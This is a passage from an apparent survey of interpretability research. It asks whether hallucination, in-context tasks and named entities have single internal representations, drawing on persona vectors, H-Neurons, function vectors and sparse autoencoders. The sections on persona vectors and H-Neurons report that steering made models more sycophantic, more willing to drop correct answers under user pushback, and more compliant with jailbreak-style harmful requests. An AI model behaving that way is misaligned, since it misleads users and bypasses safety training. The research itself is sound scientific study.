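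On this account, no part of the mechanism stands for hallucination. The known-entity units stand for familiarity, the refusal units promote refusals, and fabrication is a disposition that results from their interaction, like the tendency of Dennett's chess program to bring its queen out early. However, the account depends on a few prompts in one model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

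Models may also have more than one signal of not knowing. In an older chat model, Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues examined the activations just before the answer and looked for latents that separated right answers from wrong ones. The best had an AUROC of 0.732, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct answer about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In ordinary text, the same latent was active in sentences about undisclosed or unexplained things, such as a fire whose cause was under investigation. It may therefore represent that something is unknown, whether to the model or to the people in a news report.

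### A control built from a description

A researcher can also start from the tendency to fabricate. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated way to turn a written description of a trait into a vector. Given the trait's name and a short description, a language model writes five pairs of opposing instructions, 40 questions that should bring out the trait, and a guide for scoring answers. For hallucination, one instruction in a pair might tell the model to invent detailed answers about unfamiliar subjects, and the other to admit what it doesn't know.

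The model under study then answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the other half are kept for testing. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait, and the researchers discard answers that don't match the instruction given. They average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, use these averages to calculate a contrast vector for each layer, and keep the vector that steers best.

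They tried this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open-weight chat models. Adding the hallucination vector increased fabrication and subtracting it reduced fabrication, though strong steering also harmed the models' general abilities. For hallucination and the two other main traits, evil and sycophancy, the position of the activations along a trait's vector just before an answer correlated with how strongly the answer showed the trait (correlations of 0.75 to 0.83). When the models were trained further on various datasets, their shift along a trait's vector correlated with the change in the trait (0.76 to 0.97). Some of the datasets that increased hallucination contained only faulty mathematics.

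The hallucination vector clearly works as a control, but it is less clear what it represents. The two sets of answers differ in their instructions as well as in their amount of invented content, so the vector might represent a request to make things up. It might also represent a confident, detailed style, which true answers can share. As with any contrast vector, its existence doesn't show that the trait is a single internal state.

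### H-Neurons and over-compliance

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons. They sampled ten answers from the model to each of many trivia questions from TriviaQA, then kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer. Another model marked the words that contained the actual answer, such as a name or a date.

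For each neuron in the feed-forward layers, they measured how much it contributed to its layer's output:

contribution = length of the neuron's own output vector / length of the layer's whole output vector

They averaged this over the answer words, and separately over the other words in the response. They then trained a linear probe with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. They labeled only the answer words in wrong responses as hallucination. They labeled the answer words in right responses and all the other words as non-hallucination, which made the probe less likely to give positive weights to neurons that are active in any answer or any sentence. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

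In the six models they tested, between 1 and 35 neurons in every 100,000 qualified. Gemma 3 4B had about 35 out of roughly 348,000. The researchers then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and gave the models four tests. The first used questions with false premises, such as one about a cat's feathers. The second supplied misleading information. In the third, a user challenged a correct answer by saying "I don't think that's right". The fourth used harmful requests in prompts designed to get around the models' safety training.

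Amplifying the neurons generally made the models more likely to accept the false premise, follow the misleading information, abandon the correct answer or help with the harmful request. Suppressing the neurons generally had the opposite effect. In Gemma 3 4B, however, the tendency to give in to a user's challenge first rose and then fell as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one form of it.

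If they are right, the state is broader than hallucination. But none of the four tests measures how often a model invents answers to ordinary factual questions, and users often want a model to follow information in the prompt. Their interpretation also fits awkwardly with the finding that the probes also worked on the base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. A base model only continues text, so it is odd to describe it as complying with a user. A tendency to supply an answer wherever the text calls for one would fit both kinds of model better.

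Two later studies tested directly for an effect on factual errors. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B with stricter labels and found nine neurons using TriviaQA. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2. Cavus and colleagues count this as support for the original causal claim, but suppressing neurons that cause fabrication should not make a model less accurate. Accuracy may have fallen because they scored refusals as wrong, which would penalise a model that declined more often. It may also have fallen because they kept neurons with negative as well as positive weights, so some of the nine could have been associated with right answers.

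Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, scaled such neurons in three models and always changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. They see the neurons as markers of hallucination rather than effective controls. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' results if the neurons influence whether a model goes along with a doubtful request but have little effect on whether it answers a trivia question correctly.

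### Testing for a single state

If hallucination is one state, a detector trained on errors from one dataset should work nearly as well on another, and changing the state should affect every kind of fabrication. If it is several states, detectors should fail on kinds of error they weren't trained on, and an experimenter should be able to change one kind without affecting the others. Detector results alone wouldn't settle the question. A detector might succeed by picking up something simpler that accompanies most errors, such as low confidence in the next word. It might also fail because it learned the format of its training questions, even if the network has a common state.

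Orgad and colleagues trained probes on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and commonsense tests. They found that information about errors was strongest at the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Within a dataset, the probes worked well, with an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on arithmetic for Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model.

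Most of the probes also did better than chance on other datasets, which might suggest a common state, but a much simpler method did about as well by treating a low score for any answer token as a sign of error. The probes rarely beat this method outside their own dataset, even though the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success. The main exceptions were between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" mechanisms for encoding truthfulness.

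Tests from 2026 give different estimates of how much worse detectors perform on new material. *TriLens* (2026) describes a detector that measures how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is at each layer, and compares it with two earlier methods, ICR Probe and SAPLMA, on four benchmarks. Vaddi and Vaddi trained H-Neuron probes on six domains in five models. The table gives each detector's average AUROC.

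| Detector | Source | Same dataset or domain | Other datasets or domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriLens | *TriLens* | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| ICR Probe | *TriLens* | 0.825 | 0.738 |
| SAPLMA | *TriLens* | 0.778 | 0.678 |
| H-Neuron probes | Vaddi and Vaddi | 0.783 | 0.563 |

The H-Neuron probes did far worse on new material than the other detectors. A probe trained on trivia scored 0.861 on other trivia questions but between 0.510 and 0.634 on the other five domains. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination does not have one neural signature.

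Their choice of domains weakens this conclusion. The financial task was to label the sentiment of a sentence, the code task was to spot a security flaw, and the moral task was to judge whether an action was acceptable. Most people would not call a wrong answer on any of these a hallucination. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to shared forms of reasoning, but both tests were multiple choice, so the shared format may also have contributed. Some probes did much worse than chance. One trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, which the researchers take as evidence that the two domains have opposing mechanisms. But if a model favours "yes" in one task and "no" in another, a probe could learn to detect the answer rather than the error, and would then be wrong in the new domain.

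Transfer looks better when all the tasks are factual questions. Gao and colleagues trained their probes on trivia. Averaged over the six models, the probes correctly classified 78.8 per cent of new trivia answers, 71.4 per cent of answers about biomedicine and 80.9 per cent of responses to questions about things that don't exist. Probes using the same number of random neurons scored 62.4, 58.3 and 62.3 per cent. The one clear failure was the probe for Llama-3.1-8B, which did worse than guessing on questions about things that don't exist, with only 43.1 per cent correct.

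Cavus and colleagues also found better-than-chance transfer in all six directions between trivia, biomedical questions and general web queries. The sets of neurons overlapped only in part. Four of the eight neurons selected on biomedical questions were also among the ten from a second run on trivia, far more than expected by chance. But the trivia and web sets shared only one neuron, and the biomedical and web sets shared none. Cavus and colleagues suggest that there is a partly shared mechanism as well as others specific to each subject. The sets may also differ because many neurons carry nearly the same information. Of the 22 neurons they examined, 19 correlated strongly with neurons outside the selected set, and a penalty that keeps only a few neurons selects among near-duplicates more or less arbitrarily. So we cannot conclude from different sets of neurons that there are different states,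 or from a small set that a state is located there.

### Two readings of the evidence

If hallucination is one internal state, a model has a general signal that its answer is unreliable, and different detectors pick up parts of it with varying success. This fits the transfer between sets of factual questions, the latents that work for both songs and cities, and the modest losses in the *TriLens* comparison. The failures to transfer between trivia and sentiment would then come from grouping unrelated errors under one name, or from probes that learned the format of a task.

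On the other reading, "hallucination" names an outcome that several different processes can produce. Even errors within a single dataset support this. Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct each trivia question 30 times. When they asked which town in south-east Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered Caerleon 29 times and gave the right answer, Blaenavon, once. When they asked who wrote the novel *The Kill List*, it gave more than 20 different names. The first error looks like a false belief and the second like guessing. Across four models, probes were better at identifying questions that produced many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90) than questions that produced a consistent error (0.59 to 0.67).

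The researchers also used a probe to choose among the 30 answers. For some groups of questions, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the usual methods. The activations therefore contained information about which answer was right even when the model seldom gave it, so in these cases that information did not control whether the model gave a false answer.

That is good evidence against a single state that serves as concept, signal and control. The remaining case for a single state rests mostly on detecting errors in factual answers, where the simplest candidate is uncertainty. Uncertainty would explain why the score of the lowest-scoring token detected errors about as well as Orgad and colleagues' probes on unfamiliar datasets, and why a detector based on undecided predictions transfers well. But a model can be uncertain and guess correctly, or be confident in a wrong answer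 such as Caerleon, so a general signal of uncertainty could be a single representation without being a representation of hallucination.

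## A single task: naming a country's capital

A language model given the text "France: Paris; Japan: Tokyo; Egypt:" will usually continue with "Cairo". The prompt never mentions capitals, and the model's weights don't change as it reads, so it has to infer the task from the two examples. This is called in-context learning. The task is much narrower than coding, with one kind of input, one kind of output and nearly always one right answer. In October 2023 two groups independently reported that a model doing in-context learning encodes the task in a single vector, which an experimenter can move to another prompt.

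### Building a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the vector in the outputs of attention heads, because attention heads move information from the examples to the place where the answer begins. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Write many prompts that show a task through examples, and keep those that the model answers correctly. Record what every attention head outputs at the last token, and average each head's output over the prompts.
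2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that France might go with Tokyo and no rule is visible. Run the model on these prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. If "Cairo" goes from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scores 0.15.
3. Average each head's scores over all the tasks and keep the best heads. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2.
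4. For one task, add up the average outputs of the chosen heads. The sum is the function vector for that task.
5. Add the vector to the activations at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The new prompt can be as short as "Egypt:".

The same heads serve every task. The vectors for capitals and for plurals differ only in what those heads output.

Todd and colleagues tried more than 40 simple tasks. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six of them: antonyms, capital letters, capitals of countries, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

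| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can bring out. The vector worked especially well on capitals, where GPT-J scored 83.2 per cent without examples, compared with 19.7 per cent on past tenses. It also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the capitals vector it wrote Amsterdam.

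### Adding and subtracting tasks

Todd and colleagues then tested whether a task has parts. Given a list of countries, a model can copy the first one, copy the last one, or name the capital of the first one. They combined the vectors for these three tasks to make a fourth:

capital of last = capital of first + copy last − copy first

If each vector is the sum of one part for which item to pick and another for what to do with it, the "first" and "copy" parts cancel, leaving "last" and "capital". The table gives GPT-J's accuracy, in per cent, with ten examples, with a vector extracted from such examples, and with a composed vector.

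| Task, applied to the last item in a list | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Capitalise the first letter | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Name the company behind a product | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| Put in the past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Translate into French | 45 | 16 | 6 |

Naming a capital therefore behaves like a separate part that the model can combine with different ways of picking a country. But composed vectors beat ordinary in-context learning on only three of the eight tasks tested, and the French result shows that some tasks do not separate into parts this way.

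### Task vectors

In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, the other group, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), used the model's entire activation vector at one middle layer instead of selecting heads. The vector at the final arrow of a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" might already contain the answer for corn, so they put an unrelated item, such as plum, in corn's place before extracting the vector. They then used it to replace the activations at the arrow in a prompt containing only "Corn →".

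On 18 tasks in seven models, inserting the task vector kept 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that the models had with examples. In the LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, accuracy on capitals was 17 per cent without examples, 84 per cent with the task vector and 86 per cent with examples. Hendel and colleagues also tested the vector with examples that conflicted with it. When the examples changed verbs to the past tense but the vector came from a task with "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time, so the later layers relied mostly on the vector.

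In a later paper, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied candidate heads in three Pythia models and found that some support the right answer while others systematically suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings tested. A network does add its heads' outputs together, so the sum in step 4 is not artificial, but treating it as one compact signal can hide heads that work against each other.

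### Instructions and examples

The instruction "Map a country to its capital city: Egypt:" calls for the same answer as the list of examples. If the vector stands for the task, both prompts should produce that vector. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the function vector procedure to test this. They replaced the shuffled examples with text unrelated to the task, such as Wikipedia passages or instructions for a different task.

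Vectors extracted from instructions raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20 per cent to above 50 in the best models, but they came mostly from other heads. The 20 best heads for each kind of prompt had seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. This overlap is small but larger than chance would predict, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average.

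Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the benefit may come from changing the activations by a larger amount. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt do not produce a common representation that function vectors can reveal, but say they cannot rule out that a common representation exists.

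Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a candidate by instead selecting heads whose outputs favour words that describe the task. To see which words a vector favours, researchers can apply the language model's last step, which converts activations into predictions of the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head favours "cities" both after the instruction "The capital city of Japan is" and after a list of example countries and capitals. On average, 73 per cent of these heads were the same for instructions and examples.

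They also copied the heads' average outputs into a prompt that said only "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy on capitals by similar amounts, while outputs from prompts about Japan's currency did not. The threshold for counting a head was low, because it needed only one relevant word among its top ten in as few as a tenth of the prompts. The copying experiment is stronger evidence, though the share of performance these heads recovered ranged from 10 to 90 per cent depending on the task.

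These findings are compatible if the heads that most affect the answer differ from those that encode the task the same way across prompts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) argues that they do differ, and reports that function vectors group by question format, while a separate set of "concept vectors" groups by the concept asked about. A researcher looking for "the" representation of a task may therefore find different vectors depending on whether they search for causal effect or for consistency across prompts.

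### What the vector is specific to

The examples "France: Paris; Japan: Tokyo" fit several descriptions, so the vector could stand for "capital of", something broader such as "fact about a country", or a general instruction to copy the pattern of the examples.

The general instruction is the easiest to rule out, because it would be the same for every task and useless in a prompt with no examples to copy. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task from different examples, and the vectors clustered by task. An older account explains in-context learning by induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Todd and colleagues found that not all of the heads they identified behave this way, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats function vectors as a different mechanism from induction.

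A function vector can encode a pattern when following that pattern is the task. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a vector for sequences of the form ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Adding it to prompts without examples raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent. But sequences of the form ABB had a separate vector, so each vector was still specific to one pattern.

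Reading the signal as "fact about a country" fits badly with Yang and colleagues' currency test, because a signal that broad should have been much the same whether it came from prompts about currencies or capitals.

A closer rival is "answer with a city". Yang and colleagues' head favours the word "cities", and Todd and colleagues' capitals vector favours Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. Todd and colleagues also built a substitute vector that matched only the 100 words the original favoured most. On capitals it still scored 58.1 per cent, against 83.2 for the original, although this estimate is very uncertain. On antonyms the same substitution cut accuracy from 48.2 to 4.8 per cent. So part of the capitals vector's effect may come from favouring names of capitals, while the rest of the network picks the one that goes with Egypt. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in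 In-Context Learning* (2025) finds a similar split between heads. Some attend more to the examples' answers and help identify the range of possible answers, while others attend more to the query and help work out which is right.

Countries whose best-known city is not the capital, like Australia and Turkey, could help show whether a vector represents "capital of" or "a city that goes with this country." The first should lead to Canberra and Ankara, while the second should often lead to Sydney and Istanbul.

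### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Most of the tasks so far have one-word answers and rules that can be stated in a few words. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that no single task vector worked for a categorisation task. The information was spread across the answers in the examples, and copying the activations at all those positions worked better. In a task that tested knowledge, the information was also spread out in earlier layers but seemed to converge on one vector in later layers.

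A single vector also fails when a task includes both directions, from country to capital and from capital to country. A prompt might pair France with Paris but Tokyo with Japan, so the correct answer depends on whether the input is a country or a city. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a task vector scored near 50 per cent on such two-way tasks in Llama-7B, though the model often succeeded when the examples were in the prompt. A vector for only one direction would score about the same. The paper's explanation starts from the conjecture that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

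A prompt that asked for a country's capital and then its continent would raise a different difficulty, because the answer has more than one part. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), a vector taken from the colon before a multi-part answer was not enough to support the later parts. Inserting activations from the commas between the parts helped, though accuracy stayed below the level for single tasks. The model seems to form some of what it needs for each part only when it reaches that part. What we call one task may therefore be a series of states, each lasting a few words.

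### A relation as a linear map

A function vector can make a model name capitals, but it does not explain how the model gets from France to Paris. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied that step. Let **s** be the activations at the word "France" in a middle layer, and **o** the activations in the last layer, from which the model predicts "Paris". Many layers of complicated arithmetic lie in between. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether a much simpler formula gives nearly the same result for every country:

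**o** ≈ W**s** + **b**

Here W is a grid of numbers and **b** is a vector, and both stay the same for all subjects of a relation. Each entry of W measures how much one entry of **o** would change if one entry of **s** changed slightly, averaged over eight examples. W is then scaled up by a constant, because it otherwise underestimates the size of the changes. In GPT-J, W has almost 17 million entries, more than enough to fit eight pairs exactly, so the formula needs to be tested on whether it predicts the model's output for new subjects.

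Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, including facts, common sense, grammar and social stereotypes. For 48 per cent of them, the formula matched the model for most subjects. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method they tried matched more than 6 per cent of the time, even though GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies. They suggest that relations whose answers are names of people or companies have too many possible answers for one linear step. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), which uses a different kind of probe, finds that relational properties are largely linear, especially tense.

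Hernandez and colleagues also used the formula in reverse to calculate how to change the activations for Miles Davis so that the formula would give "guitar" instead of "trumpet". In many cases, such changes made the model itself give the new answer. In another experiment, they stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and let the model complete a third statement. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model's first choice was the true answer 2 per cent of the time, while applying the relation's formula to the activations at the subject gave the true answer 54 per cent of the time. So the activations for "England" can contain the capital even when the model is about to write something else.

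W may not be specific enough to be called the model's representation of "capital of". In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found that such maps are often less specific than their names. They applied the map for each relation to the subjects of all the others. Most maps did best on their own relation, but some also scored above 70 per cent on another. For instance, a map from capital cities to their countries and a map from foods to their countries both pick out a general property, "country of X". Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties of this kind rather than distinct relations.

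Some of the overlap is probably due to spelling. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, many of which, such as "smallest", begin with the same letter as the plain adjective. It is also hard to treat W as a representation, because researchers calculate it to summarise what many layers do together, and any single component of the network may not contain it.

### Representing the task or triggering it

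Todd and colleagues say that a function vector "represents" a task and also that it "triggers" the task. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) uses both descriptions in a single passage. These are different claims, because a vector could trigger a task without representing it.

There is good evidence that the vector is a trigger. It works when added in the early or middle layers but loses most of its effect in the late ones, which suggests that later parts of the network carry out the task. The experiment with ABA sequences tested this directly. When the researchers disabled nine heads that read out the answer, the vector raised accuracy to only 13 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when the heads were intact. The ability to name capitals is therefore a disposition of the larger network, which the vector triggers. This reading also fits the finding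 that different formats produce different vectors, since several vectors can trigger the same ability.

The argument for representation is that the vectors are less arbitrary than keys. Keys can't be combined to make one for a new door, but adding two vectors and subtracting a third produced a working vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list. In LLaMA 13B, the task vector for capitals also favours the words "capital" and "cities", which were not in the prompt. The equivalent vector in Pythia 12B, however, favours mostly single letters and common short words.

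The model's errors are another reason to call this signal a representation. Examples that pair products with their makers may also fit the task of pairing products with countries. Yang and colleagues found that such ambiguous examples can activate the signal for the wrong task, and that strengthening the signal for the right task corrected some of the model's wrong answers. It makes sense to say that the model, unlike a key in the wrong lock, has misread the examples.

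The capitals vector can be both a trigger and a representation. It carries information about the examples, and later layers use it to produce the answer. This fits Williams and colleagues' narrower definition and makes the vector a stronger candidate for a representation than one that only improves a model's coding.

The vector's content is harder to state. It could be a report, "these examples pair countries with their capitals", or an instruction, "give the capital". In normal use it can be read as both, just as a waiter's note is both a record of the customer's order and an instruction to the cook. An experimenter can separate the two by adding the vector to a prompt that contains only "Egypt:". The model still answers "Cairo", even though there are no examples for a report to describe.

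## A single named thing: the Golden Gate Bridge and Einstein

It is hard to say what a task vector stands for, because a task is something the model does. This is easier for a named thing like the Golden Gate Bridge, which exists outside the model, but it is still hard to decide what counts as one unit. A model trained on text about San Francisco might have a single state for the bridge, a state for the whole city that also covers the bridge, or a set of states for bridges, California and tourist attractions that are active together only when a text mentions the bridge.

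Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). How specific their latents are depends on the dictionary size researchers choose. For the same model, a small dictionary might have a latent for San Francisco and a large one a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. That is a difference between the dictionaries, and showing which one fits the model better takes further argument.

### The training objective

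An SAE takes an activation vector **x** from the model, computes how active each latent should be, and adds up the latents' directions in those amounts. The result is an approximation, **x̂**:

**x̂** = f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₘ**d**ₘ + **b**

Here m is the size of the dictionary, fᵢ is the activation of latent i, **d**ᵢ is its direction, and **b** is a fixed offset. The activations are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero on any one input. Training adjusts the SAE to minimise

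loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λS(f)

The squared distance between **x** and **x̂** is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more latents become active or as their activations increase, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the k most active latents on each input.

The formula favours common things because training averages the loss over a large body of text. Suppose lacking a latent for a concept adds 1 to the error whenever it occurs. A concept that occurs once in a thousand tokens then adds 0.001 to the average loss, and one that occurs once in a million adds 0.000001. If only one latent is left, using it for the common concept reduces the loss a thousand times as much as using it for the rare one. The formula has no term for meaning, or for whether the model uses a direction.

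### From base64 to the Golden Gate Bridge

An early example of how an SAE's size affects how specific its latents are involves base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on a small one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, which seemed to respond to all of it. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, one responding mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more. Researchers call this feature splitting.

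The split between letters and digits matched a difference in the model's predictions. The tokenizer combines neighbouring digits into a single token, so another digit rarely follows a digit token, and the digit latent gave much less weight to digits as the next token. The narrower latents therefore captured something the model had learned. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", while smaller dictionaries return less specific features that span roughly the same range. They also noticed that splitting is more complicated than a branching tree, because latents can merge as well as divide as the dictionary grows.

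Templeton and colleagues later trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, the model with the code-error latent. The largest dictionary had a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed this latent's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco landmarks, had directions similar to the bridge latent's, and a smaller dictionary had a broader latent for San Francisco.

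"Scaling Monosemanticity" also found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. As a rough rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens gets its own latent only when the dictionary has about a billion working latents. If a dictionary has no latent for a minor bridge, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the bridge, because the dictionary may just be too small.

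### Looking for canonical units

A larger dictionary might divide what a smaller one already covers, as with base64, or add things the smaller one missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a way to tell these apart in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They asked whether SAEs of any size find what they call canonical units, a set that is unique (there is no equally good alternative), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be broken into smaller ones).

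They used eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Each dictionary was twice the size of the one before, from 768 latents to 98,304. They also used two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

SAE stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding latents from a larger one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the latent supplies information the smaller SAE lacked and is called a novel latent. If the error increases, the smaller SAE already had something similar, and the sum counts the same contribution twice. This kind of latent is called a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

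Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. The second-smallest dictionary had 1,536 latents, of which 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it much above 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 2.70 on inputs where this latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. In the SAE that had the latent, the error rose much less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

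They went step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping the similar ones, and reconstruction improved on average during both operations. So the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. But the sorting rule is crude. A latent that combined three unrelated latents from a smaller dictionary in equal parts would have a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so the rule would classify it as novel even though it added nothing. They also had to lower the threshold to 0.4 for Gemma.

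### Blue squares and Einstein

Some reconstruction latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations. Leask and colleagues use an imaginary network that represents objects in three colours and three shapes to explain why this can happen. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only "blue square". Both dictionaries reconstruct every object perfectly, but the larger one uses half as many active latents, so its sparsity penalty is lower.

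In this example the latents become narrower as the dictionary grows, but they don't become more basic. "Blue square" is more specific than "blue" but less basic.

To look for such combinations in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained what they call a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents rather than on a model's activations. They used 2,304 meta-latents to describe each of the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries as a sum of about four meta-latents on average. The latent for Einstein broke down into science, Germany and famous people, among other things.

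| Latent | Its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | sporting activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R, activities and actions |
| Android | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The researchers checked whether these breakdowns made sense by giving a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled latents from an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the rest of the meta-SAE, it reconstructed the latents' directions almost as well. They concluded that latents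 in large dictionaries are often combinations of those in smaller ones, and so are not atomic.

The breakdowns are incomplete, though, because the meta-SAE accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. "Scientist", "German" and "famous" also describe Max Planck, and some of what distinguishes Einstein from him may lie in the other 45 per cent. The capital E also helps to distinguish them, but it is only a fact about Einstein's name.

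A latent can also stand for one thing even if its direction has parts, just as the name "Newcastle" contains "new" and "castle" but refers to one city. A latent that is active only for Einstein is a good candidate for representing him, whatever other directions it resembles. In the terms used earlier, Leask and colleagues divided the vehicle, but this doesn't show that its content is several things.

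### Absorption

The sparsity penalty can also create gaps in a broad latent, which is called feature absorption. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) illustrates this with India and Asia. Suppose a text about India produces activations that contain a direction for India and another for Asia. An SAE could use a separate latent for each. But if the India latent's direction already includes the Asia direction, the SAE can reconstruct the activations just as well with the Asia latent inactive, which lowers the penalty. A researcher might still label that latent "Asia", although it now responds to Asia except India.

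Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024), which studies latents for the first letter of a word. First letters make a good test because the right answer is always clear. In their case study, the latent for a letter stayed inactive on a word that began with it, while another latent carried the information about the letter and affected the model's answer. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent that responds to 95 per cent of tokens beginning with S and misses an arbitrary 5 per cent. Several other latents often cover the missed tokens.

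Chanin and colleagues compared the latents with linear probes on the same activations, and no SAE matched the probes. SAEs with few active latents tended to have first-letter latents that were seldom wrong but missed many words. With more active latents, they tended to miss fewer words but be wrong more often. Adjusting the settings reduced absorption but did not remove it. The letter could still be recovered from the activations with a probe, so the gaps came from the SAE, not the model. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

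Absorption makes it risky to infer what a latent represents from the examples that activate it most strongly. A latent that seems to represent San Francisco landmarks might be inactive for the Golden Gate Bridge, because the bridge has its own latent.

### Random seeds and nested dictionaries

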